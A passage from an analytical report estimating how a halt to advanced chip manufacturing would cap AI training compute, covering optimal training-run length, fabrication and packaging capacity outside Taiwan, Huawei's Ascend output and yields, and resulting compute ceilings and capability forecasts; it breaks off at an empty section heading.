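Ending hardware progress lengthens the best run by only two or three months if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, because algorithms account for most of g. Sevilla and colleagues called the algorithmic rate the biggest uncertainty in their model and suspected that their figure was too low, so a best length of 11 months is more credible than 22. Epoch AI's interval for algorithmic progress, two- to sixfold a year, gives best lengths of 7 to 17 months. Chip attrition makes waiting slightly less worthwhile, but at 9 percent a year it adds only about two weeks to the best length.

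If algorithms stopped improving too, the exponential factor would stay at 1 and the developer would get T − S, which is always larger for an earlier start. The formula would then set no limit on the length of a run. A cutoff would probably slow algorithmic progress, since experiments also need chips, but not end it. If algorithms improved 1.2-fold a year, the best length for a run would be five and a half years.

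Rising budgets shorten training runs in normal times. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that spending on runs was growing 2.8-fold a year. A developer that has to buy all its chips at the start of a run therefore benefits from waiting for a larger budget. This reduces the best run length from 43 months to 9, or from 15 months to 6.5 if algorithms are also improving.

A developer that can add chips during a run has no such reason to wait for money, and with hardware progress alone the best run length is again 43 months. If algorithms also improve, the best length falls to 10 months in a case that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026. The developer chooses its methods at the start, but most of its chips arrive near the end, so starting later loses little computation and allows better methods for the whole run.

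Something similar could happen after a cutoff, while a developer was still gathering existing chips. The developer in the earlier example, which takes six years to collect half of the world's stock, expands its fleet by about 70 percent a year. If it could not add chips to a run in progress, that growth would cut the best run length from 11 months to about 7.

In normal times, renters can also wait until shortly before the deadline and rent many more chips for a short run. This works only while the run needs a small share of the chips available. A developer already using half of the world's stock could not make up for a late start this way.

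### How long frontier runs last

Developers rarely publish durations. The table shows some of the language models in a list by Epoch AI that goes up to July 2025.

| Model | Published | Days of training | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
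| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 133 | 2.7 × 10^24 |

Much of the 1.4-fold annual growth in training duration since 2020 came early in that period. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, training compute rose 17-fold while duration did not rise. Extrapolating the trend since 2020, Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs instead lengthened at the same rate from Grok 3's 90 days, they would reach the limit in spring 2028.

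The two longest runs in the table used about a hundredth as much compute as Grok 3. Falcon-180B's developers had only 4,096 chips and trained for twice as long as xAI did. So developers with few chips accept long runs, at least when they are not competing for the lead. The longest run on the full list trained OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, for 296 days.

There is little evidence on how long the newest models took to train. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas and called the run its largest yet, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The article includes no training duration from OpenAI. In *GPT 6*, Thompson (2026) estimates that pretraining ran from roughly January to July 2026, followed by reinforcement learning with a two-week pause in August.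 If these unofficial dates are right, pretraining alone took about six months, twice as long as Grok 3.

If the GPUs were Blackwells at 2.5 H100-equivalents each, running at 35 percent utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP a month in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 2.3 × 10^26 in 16-bit. Even at the 16-bit rate, three extra months would add more than Grok 4's estimated training compute.

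### Does the theory describe what developers do?

Known durations are mostly well within the calculated limits, but many other theories would fit that fact. A student project in 2023 tested this one on 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest limit at the time, 5.4 months. But the project did not find the trade-off behind the theory. On average, developers used GPUs that were two and a half years old, so they got about half the performance per dollar they could have had. Longer runs did not generally use worse hardware than shorter runs from the same year.

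This makes sense because a developer that postpones a three-month run by a few weeks will usually get the same chips, as new generations come out only every one to two years. The developer also keeps the chips afterwards, so buying them just before the deadline is much less wasteful than the formula implies.

Sevilla and colleagues anticipated part of the objection, arguing that even if nobody plans a run this way, the developer that happens to come closest to the best length will release the model trained with the most compute. The training times of the largest models don't support this. GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 3 each trained for about three months, while even the shortest case in the 2022 article was 6.5 months.

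A researcher at Epoch AI later replied to the student project. He conceded that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and customers they lose by releasing later. But he expected an upper limit of about a year as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates. This is a reasonable defence of the limit, but it means the formula doesn't describe how developers actually choose. It also means that a cutoff would not lengthen runs merely by ending hardware progress. Developers would train for longer because they had fewer other ways to scale up their runs, and only if they could tolerate the losses from releasing later.

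### The costs of a longer run

OpenAI's choices in 2025 show how strong the pressure to release can be. It trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though it expected its spending on research and development compute to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion that year. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 for longer but probably chose not to because of competition. According to Thompson's timeline, OpenAI released seven more models in the 13 months after GPT-5. A company that put its best chips into an 11-month run would have to compete during that time with the models it already had.

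The pressure to keep training runs short might ease after a cutoff, since rivals would be short of new chips too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as the likely maximum under current conditions, but notes that runs could last longer if developers expected slower progress in hardware and algorithms, or slower growth in investment. A rival with newer algorithms could still release a good model after a three-month run and take customers from a developer in the middle of a longer one.

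A long run also leaves more time for something to go wrong. Most faults cost only the work since the last saved copy, but some problems, such as a flaw in the data or an unstable design, can ruin weeks of training before anyone notices. Suppose that the chance of having to abandon the whole run is 5 percent a month. A three-month run then has an 86 percent chance of finishing, and an 11-month run 57 percent. If λ is this risk expressed as a yearly rate, the expected result is proportional to

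(T − S) × e^(gS) × e^(−λ(T − S)),

and the best length becomes 1/(g + λ). A risk of 5 percent a month (λ ≈ 0.6) would cut the best length at threefold algorithmic progress from 11 months to 7. It would also keep a limit in place if algorithms stopped improving, at about 20 months. The 5 percent is invented, and saved copies make total loss much rarer than ordinary failures, so the true effect is probably smaller.

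Longer runs also need more training data. If a developer divides extra compute evenly between a larger model and more text, tripling the compute takes 1.7 times as much text. The 40-trillion-token run in the earlier example would then need 69 trillion tokens. A developer without that much good text could repeat what it has, with diminishing benefit each time, or make the model larger than usual. It could also spend the extra months on reinforcement learning, although that requires enough problems with answers a grader can check.

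A longer run keeps its chips from other work for more time. If OpenAI extended the single 100-day run in the earlier example to 300 days on the same chips, final training would take 15 percent of its yearly compute instead of 5, the same as if it had tripled the number of chips for 100 days. That would leave less compute for experiments or customers. Longer runs do ease the network limits on large clusters.

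### Continuing from an earlier model

The choice between starting now and waiting is less stark when a developer can apply better methods to the model it already has, as developers often do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called GPT-5.5 "a new base" in April 2026, according to Thompson, which suggests that at least some of the four releases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 built on an older base. Smaller developers also adapt existing language models. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 25,000 GPU-hours for the main phase of continued pretraining, which covered 974 billion tokens. A thousand H200s could complete that phase in about a day.

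If a developer could apply every new method to the model it was already training, it would have no reason to wait at all. It would start now and take up improvements as they arrived. In practice some improvements, such as better data or a better reward signal, fit an existing model easily, while a new architecture may need a fresh start. Let φ be the share of algorithmic progress (measured in logarithms) that the developer can adopt during a run. The best length is then

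L = ln(1 / (1 − φ)) / (φ × g).

When φ is close to zero, the best run length is close to the earlier 1/g. With threefold algorithmic progress and no new hardware, the best length rises from 11 months to 15 if half of the progress carries over, and to 28 if nine-tenths does. Nobody has measured φ for frontier models, so these lengths are only illustrations.

OpenAI Five is a reason not to assume that φ is close to 1. Its developers repeatedly changed the system's design during training, in ways that preserved what it had already learned. When they later trained a new model from scratch with the final design, it needed about a fifth as much training and beat the original in 98 percent of games. They could not have started with that design, because they found it during the original run, but by the end of that run, continuing to train the old model was an inefficient use of compute.

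With a frozen chip stock, a developer could combine the two approaches by training one base model for years, releasing improved versions of it every few months, and starting over only when better methods had accumulated. The releases would reduce the commercial cost of a long run. If the developer counted all the work on the same base as one run, its training compute would keep rising, but only as fast as the chips could perform operations.

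### What a threefold longer run adds

A developer that trains for 300 days instead of 100 gets three times the training compute from the same chips. At the old trend of fivefold growth a year, this is equal to

log 3 / log 5 ≈ 0.7 years of growth,

or about eight months. The gain in capability could be smaller. For the same release date, the longer run has to start 200 days earlier, and with threefold algorithmic progress those older methods make each operation worth only 55 percent as much. The effective gain is then 3 × 0.55 ≈ 1.6-fold, or less than four months of growth, unless the developer can adopt some of the new methods on the way. If a cutoff slowed algorithmic progress, the gain would be closer to the full threefold.

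Developers may use up some of this room before a cutoff. If durations grew 1.4-fold a year again, the whole factor of three would be gone in a little over three years.

Longer runs also give only a one-time increase in training compute. After a developer moves to 300-day runs, each new 300-day run on the same chips is no larger than the last. To keep training compute growing at its old rate only by lengthening runs, a developer that began with 100-day runs would need a 500-day run one year after the cutoff and a 2,500-day run, nearly seven years long, the year after that.

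## Chips that could still be made on older or surviving production lines

At 9 percent annual attrition, surviving plants would have to supply about 3.5 million H100e a year to maintain a stock of 39 million H100e. In a Taiwan cutoff, TSMC's Arizona plant could probably make enough dies for that, so packaging would limit supply more than die production would. A full cutoff would leave only older processes, like those that already supply Huawei in China.

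### If only Taiwan's plants stop

TSMC's first Arizona plant uses a 4-nanometre process, the same generation as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so it could keep making a current design. In July 2026 the plant was increasing its output and contributing to profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). When TSMC announced the plant in 2020, it planned for 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer is a 30-centimetre silicon disc on which a plant prints many dies at once. Actual output may differ, and Apple and other customers also want a share of it.

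The other Arizona plants would come too late for a cutoff in 2026. TSMC intends to start 3-nanometre volume production at the second plant in the second half of 2027 and to move equipment into the third in September of that year, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026).

Samsung and Intel also have advanced processes. Samsung makes 3- and 2-nanometre chips in South Korea, and Intel sells laptop processors made on its newest process, 18A. Neither company publishes monthly wafer counts or yields (the share of dies that work) for these lines. The larger obstacle is that engineers design a chip around one manufacturer's transistors and layout rules. Adapting it to a different process takes years, according to Stratechery. Companies whose chips Samsung or Intel already makes could immediately order more, but Nvidia and Google could expect little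 help with their main accelerators in the first two or three years.

### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies. The stacks sit beside the logic die on an interposer, a slice of silicon with thousands of fine wires that carry data between them. TSMC calls its version of this packaging CoWoS. A shortage of memory or packaging can stop production even when logic dies are plentiful.

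CoWoS is a mature process, and Chen (2026) reports yields above 98 percent in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. But packaging capacity is scarce, and TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* calls it one of the biggest constraints on accelerator production. The interposer usually contains only wiring, so manufacturers can print it with old equipment. Assembling large packages precisely and in volume is harder. Intel, Samsung and the American company Amkor also package advanced chips and could take over some of TSMC's work, though they would first have to adapt and test each design on their own lines.

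Until then, Nvidia could make chips that need no interposer, such as the RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card for workstations and servers that uses ordinary graphics memory. Its peak speed is 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 4-bit precision, and about half an H100e at 8-bit precision. However, its memory supplies only 1.6 terabytes a second, a fifth of a B200's bandwidth. Such cards are best at processing long prompts, the part of serving that depends most on arithmetic. Using them for this could free other chips for training.

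High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be less of a problem in a Taiwan cutoff, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of theirs in South Korea. In a full cutoff, HBM supply would depend on the cause. Losing ASML would also hurt memory makers, which use its extreme ultraviolet machines for some layers of their newest products, but a treaty that banned only advanced logic would leave them with far more HBM than the remaining logic plants could use.

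### What an older process costs

An older process fits fewer transistors into the same area, and each one uses more energy or runs more slowly. Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 show how much this matters, because their dies are all about the same size, between 814 and 826 square millimetres. The figures below are from Nvidia's specifications.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 4 nm |
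| Transistors (billions) | 21.1 | 54.2 | 80 |
| Millions of transistors per mm² | 26 | 66 | 98 |
| Clock speed (GHz) | 1.53 | 1.41 | 1.83 |
| Trillion 16-bit operations per second | 125 | 312 | 989 |
| Picojoules per 16-bit operation | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

A chip's speed is the product of its number of transistors, its clock speed, and the operations that each transistor contributes per clock tick. The last factor depends mainly on design. The two steps between the chips then break down as follows:

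V100 to A100: 2.57 × 0.92 × 1.05 ≈ 2.5

A100 to H100: 1.48 × 1.30 × 1.65 ≈ 3.2

Nearly all of the A100's improvement came from the extra transistors that the 7-nanometre process allowed. For the H100, better design contributed more than density did. Its clock speed rose because of a better process and a higher power limit (700 watts instead of 400), and these two effects are hard to separate. The H100 can also calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which doubles its speed again without requiring a new process.

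A company that returned to an old process would therefore not have to make the old chip. Suppose it kept the A100's transistor count and clock speed but matched the H100's operations per transistor and used 8-bit numbers. The result would be

312 × 1.65 × 2 ≈ 1,030 trillion operations per second,

or 0.52 H100e. That is more than three times what an A100 contributes to a run that uses 8-bit floating point on newer chips. The same calculation for the V100's 12-nanometre process gives 0.22 H100e. Both figures could be too high, since parts of the H100's design may work well only with a larger number of transistors.

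Huawei's Ascend 950 supports the first figure. It has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, so their total area is close to the A100's. The Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the dies on a 7-nanometre-class process called N+3. Epoch AI puts the chip's 8-bit speed at 10^15 operations per second, half that of an H100.

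SMIC makes chips on its N+3 process without extreme ultraviolet machines, which export controls keep out of China. It prints the finest layers in several passes with older machines, which costs more and creates more chances for error. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report that their team took apart a Huawei phone processor and found that N+3 packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its next generation of chips, is about twice as dense.

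One core in the same phone processor has almost the same architecture as in the previous model, which SMIC made on N+2, but takes up 22 percent less area. Most of that reduction must come from the manufacturing process rather than the design. Energy efficiency did not improve as reliably. The core does 17 percent more integer work per clock cycle, but its power consumption rose faster than its speed, so it does 7 percent less work per watt.

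The gap with the best phone chips is much larger in energy use than in density. Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's low-power core is 20 percent faster on integer work than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5. Apple also has better designs, so its better process explains only part of this fivefold difference in energy use.

### Huawei's output

Huawei is the closest real case of a company cut off from the leading edge. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, and expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e. The table shows Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's production by memory source.

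| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign HBM. The older 910C has also relied on foreign logic dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to exhaust its main stockpile of HBM in 2026. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100e a year even in 2028.

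Memory currently limits chip production more than logic capacity does. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, while the logic plants could have supported more than 5 million. Huawei partly avoided this limit with the 950PR, a chip meant for reading prompts. It uses slower memory, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), the company admitted at its September 2026 conference that demand still exceeds what it can make.

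Estimates of China's logic capacity disagree. Chinese plants made fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres in early 2026, according to Nikkei sources cited in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Patel and colleagues estimated 60,000 for SMIC alone that year and called this conservative. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts capacity for all processes of 22 nanometres and below at 50,000 to 60,000, which fits better with the lower estimate. SMIC has also used most of its advanced wafers for phone processors, which are smaller than AI chips and so easier to make without defects.

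### Yield

If defects are scattered at random over a wafer, the share of dies without one is

yield = e^(−A × D),

where A is the die's area and D the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI uses an example in which 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same rate, 35 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, 18 percent of the 665-square-millimetre dies in the 910C, and only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies.

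The 70 percent is an assumption, but the results are close to a reported figure. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that about 20 percent of the largest dies work at Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. Manufacturers can sell some faulty dies as slower chips by switching off the damaged parts.

By the formula, a wafer of 400-square-millimetre dies has about twice as much usable silicon as a wafer of 665-square-millimetre dies. This is probably why Huawei moved from two large dies in the 910C to two smaller ones in the 950.

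### Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses these chips, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 81,000 H100 equivalents in operation, or 5.5 percent of the 1.48 million that Epoch AI has listed for Colossus 2. It projects 104,000 for late December, or 7 percent, so the published estimate may include the next building.

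Horinger has 170 megawatts of IT power, or 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 840 watts at Colossus 2. Horinger uses 910Bs and 910Cs, and the newer Ascend 950 may be more efficient. Still, a developer using chips made on older processes would need much more electricity for the same run. Huawei has few alternatives in China, and the extra power demand has not stopped it from building. Workers began clearing the land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025.

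Peak speed also overstates what the chips contribute to training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. Ascends have worked better for serving users. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, runs on them, and Huawei had adapted its full line of Ascend systems for the model by the day of release.

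### How many chips would arrive each year

The flow of new chips can be estimated as

wafers per year × usable dies per wafer × H100e per die.

A wafer has room for about 63 H100-sized dies, or about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. Some dies fail on the wafer and others fail during packaging, so the number of usable dies depends on both yields.

| | Taiwan cutoff, low | Taiwan cutoff, high | Full cutoff, low | Full cutoff, high |
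|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month for AI chips | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 70 | 63 | 143 | 143 |
| Die yield | 60% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Packaging yield | 80% | 98% | 80% | 80% |
| H100e per die | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Millions of H100e a year | 2.0 | 14.8 | 0.7 | 10.3 |
| Share of a 39 million stock | 5% | 38% | 2% | 26% |
| Growth after 9% attrition | −4% | +29% | −7% | +17% |

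The Taiwan columns cover only TSMC's first Arizona plant. In the low case, half of its planned capacity goes to chips like the RTX Pro 6000, because nobody can provide enough advanced packaging. In the high case, the plant makes only Blackwell dies, and other companies package them as well as TSMC does. The die yields are assumptions, since TSMC publishes none for chips of this size. The high case comes to 5.9 million two-die chips a year, as many as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. One plant could make enough dies for this because accelerators use few wafers. Packaging them all is much less likely than making them, at least in the first year.

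The full-cutoff columns are based on a chip like the Ascend 950. The low case uses Cambricon's yield and half of the smaller estimate of China's capacity. The high case uses Patel and colleagues' full estimate of SMIC's capacity and a yield somewhat better than the defect formula predicts. As a check, the low case is close to Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2026, though that forecast includes chips made with stockpiled parts.

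The high case for a full cutoff is hard to reach because it requires so much memory. It assumes production of about 21 million two-die chips, which would need about 2 billion gigabytes of HBM at 96 gigabytes each. By comparison, Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would need about 1.7 billion gigabytes at 288 gigabytes each, the capacity of a B300. South Korean factories could supply the 2 billion gigabytes only if they survived the cutoff and their governments allowed sales to China. With Chinese memory alone, chip production would be closer to the low case.

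TSMC and Samsung also have 7-nanometre lines, which could add to the total if they survived. So could the 12- to 16-nanometre lines that several companies run in Asia, the United States and Europe. These processes are old enough to have high yields. If 80 percent of the dies worked and each of those supplied 0.22 H100e, a 12-nanometre wafer would provide about 9 H100e after packaging losses, compared with about 10 from a wafer of Ascend 950 dies at a 35 percent yield. Every 10,000 wafers a month at 12 nanometres would add about 1.1 million H100e a year. However, matching the computing power of 7-nanometre Ascend chips would take more than twice as many packages and more electricity.

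These older lines would also keep running after a Taiwan cutoff. However, Chinese chips would probably stay in China and would not enlarge American developers' fleets, particularly if a war over Taiwan caused the cutoff.

In the middle of these ranges, whether the stock grows depends on the attrition rate. At 3 percent a year, the stock in the low Taiwan case would grow by 2 percent a year instead of slowly shrinking. At 25 percent, even the high case for a full cutoff would barely keep the stock level. With a constant flow of chips and 9 percent attrition, the stock after five years would be 2.2 times its starting size in the high case for a Taiwan cutoff and 1.7 times in the high case for a full cutoff. On the old trend, training compute would grow by the same factors in six and four months, respectively. In the low cases, the stock would shrink to 85 and 71 percent of its starting size,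 respectively, compared with 64 percent if no new chips arrived.

### How long expansion would take

Better chip designs could increase the computing power the remaining production lines supply each year, even with the same number of wafers. From the V100 to the H100, operations per transistor per clock cycle rose about 12 percent a year, excluding gains from smaller number formats.

Huawei plans much faster progress, but mostly per chip rather than per wafer. The Ascend 960, now due in early 2027, and the 970, due in 2028, should each be twice as fast as the chip before, according to Epoch AI. The 960 uses the same process as the 950, and the 970's process is only about 20 percent denser, so most of the increase must come from putting more silicon into each package, which uses more wafers. LogicFolding, Huawei's plan to stack logic dies, should reach the Ascend line in 2030. Stacking shortens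 the wires inside a chip, but it also uses more silicon per chip because each layer needs its own working die.

New plants take longer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that building one takes two to three years and that the company's rising investment would add significant capacity only in 2028 and 2029, according to Stratechery. A plant for 2-nanometre chips costs $25 billion to $35 billion. Hartware reports that TSMC has cut the time for setting up plants abroad from six quarters to four or five, but this may cover only part of the work, because Wei's estimate is longer. After a Taiwan cutoff, machines ordered for the island could go to Arizona instead, but experienced engineers might be harder to replace.

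If Taiwan were cut off later, more capacity would survive elsewhere. Plants outside Taiwan could account for about 20 percent of TSMC's total capacity by 2028, and plants in the United States could account for about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below by 2030. TSMC plans as many as ten chip plants and two packaging plants in Arizona, but it has no construction timetable for the latest additions.

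China aims to reach 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres within one to two years, and to add another 500,000 by 2030. Its memory makers are also expanding. CXMT, the largest, could go from starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, according to a SemiAnalysis forecast that Epoch AI uses. It takes five months to get from starting an HBM wafer to finishing an accelerator. These plans and forecasts assume that China can still buy or build the machines it needs, which a full cutoff might prevent.

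In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China's HBM production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. By then, after four years of the low full-cutoff case, the world's stock would have shrunk to about 30 million H100e. Huawei's output that year would add 40 to 60 percent to that stock, before attrition. A full cutoff that left China free to expand could therefore stop the stock from growing for several years, but not permanently, and most of the new chips would belong to Chinese companies.

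## The compute ceiling and the path of capability after a cutoff

If all 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 worked on one training run for 100 days, they would perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so at 30 percent utilisation the total is

20,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 8,640,000 ≈ 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

That total is 100 times Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, equivalent to about 2.9 years of growth at the old rate of 5x per year (log 100 / log 5 ≈ 2.9). Using 8-bit arithmetic would double the total, adding the equivalent of about five months of growth.

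This is only a check on the scale. No developer could put every chip into one run, the stock has roughly doubled since 2025, and newer models have probably used more training compute than Grok 4, which narrows the gap.

### Three ceilings

The table multiplies the separate factors for a cutoff in late 2026, when the stock was about 39 million H100e. It assumes 8-bit arithmetic, 30 percent utilisation and a run that starts two years after the cutoff, because gathering the chips would take time.

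| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock (millions of H100e) | 33 | 39 | 60 |
| Share used for the run | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Duration (days) | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Efficiency of mixed hardware | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| Efficiency after splitting the run among sites | 87% | 63% | 40% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7.1 × 10^27 | 4.3 × 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^29 |
| Multiple of Grok 4 | 14 | 87 | 280 |
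| Years of trend growth | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

In the low case, no new chips arrive and 9 percent of the stock fails each year. In the middle case, surviving plants replace the failed chips, and in the high case, TSMC's Arizona plant supplies as many chips as it plausibly could.

A training run would use 5 percent of the world's chips if a developer with a tenth of them put half of its chips into the run. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest developers have a little under half of the world's chips. If they pooled half of theirs, the run would use about 20 percent of the world's stock. A run that used 50 percent would probably require a government order.

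Efficiency falls from left to right because a larger run has to use more kinds of chips at more sites. The splitting losses come from applying the DiLoCo penalty of M^0.2 to 2, 10 and 100 sites. A developer that built a very fast network could avoid most of these losses, which would raise the high ceiling to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

The high ceiling is 20 times the low one, mostly because of the tenfold difference in share. The limit on training compute after a cutoff therefore depends more on who controls the chips than on how well engineers can connect them. Reaching even the low ceiling would take only about as much computing power as Colossus 2 already has.

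These ceilings could be too high. If heavy use of reinforcement learning lowered utilisation to 10 percent, each ceiling would fall to a third of its value in the table. The table also doesn't account for the older algorithms that long runs use.

### How much of the headroom is already gone

If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it would have reached about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026. Six months of pretraining for GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Blackwells would use about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP at 16-bit precision or 2.7 × 10^27 at 8-bit, though the duration and the type of chip are guesses.

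The table shows how many years of trend growth each ceiling leaves, depending on the size of the largest run at the cutoff.

| Largest run so far (FLOP) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 1.4 × 10^27 (Astra, 16-bit) | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 2.7 × 10^27 (Astra, 8-bit) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 3.7 × 10^27 (on trend) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Each year of unreported growth removes a year of headroom. This uncertainty matters most for the low ceiling, which would be only about twice the size of a current run if growth has stayed on trend. The calculations below use that last row because the fivefold trend has held since 2020 and guesses about Astra are within a factor of three of it.

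### How capability depends on compute

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. At 50 percent success, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Compute was also growing exponentially, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how the two trends are connected.

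Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt = k × A^(1 − b) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier for better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, which describes research, E is experiment compute, λ is how strongly progress responds to it, and k is a constant. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. A fixed amount of research improves algorithms by the same percentage every year if b is 0, and by the same absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage, if b is 1.

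From the first equation,

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A),

where γ is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1 percent rise in effective compute. In the second equation, steady growth in E brings the growth of A to a steady rate of λ/b times the growth of E. At that rate, the increase in experiments exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the result is

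growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/b) × growth of compute.

Time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/b at OpenAI. With that γ and algorithms held fixed, ten times as much training compute would multiply the time horizon by 2.8. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds the same amount to the logarithm of the time horizon, which is a specific form of the logarithmic premise.

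The model rests on the strong assumption that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Its second equation leaves out researchers, whether human or AI. The paper also includes a version with human researchers, in which halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by 45 percent instead of 50. In that version, if compute stopped growing but OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, algorithms would eventually improve about 1.35-fold a year and the time horizon would lengthen by 15 percent a year.

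### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, using two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

They then fitted lines with the same slope to all 30 data points, letting only the lines' heights differ for each combination of model family and benchmark. On logarithmic scales, training compute explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation in time horizon (R² = 0.906).

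The largest models did somewhat worse than the lines predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, so the largest had too little for their size. To adjust for this, the researchers replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error. This raised the R² to 0.949, but some of the flattening remained. A curve that bends downwards fitted better still, with an R² of 0.972.

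This is limited support for the logarithmic premise. The points cover about four orders of magnitude in compute, but they come from only two model families, and the same few models appear several times with different benchmarks. The largest model, Llama 3.1-405B, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about a thousandth of the middle ceiling. If returns are diminishing, increasing compute to the ceiling would improve capability less than a straight line implies.

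*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points for each natural-log unit of training compute, or 10.5 points for a fivefold increase. If current runs are on trend, the middle ceiling leaves room for a 12-fold increase in compute, which would add about 16 points. The index has recently risen that much in 14 months.

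### Delays under OpenAI's spending plan

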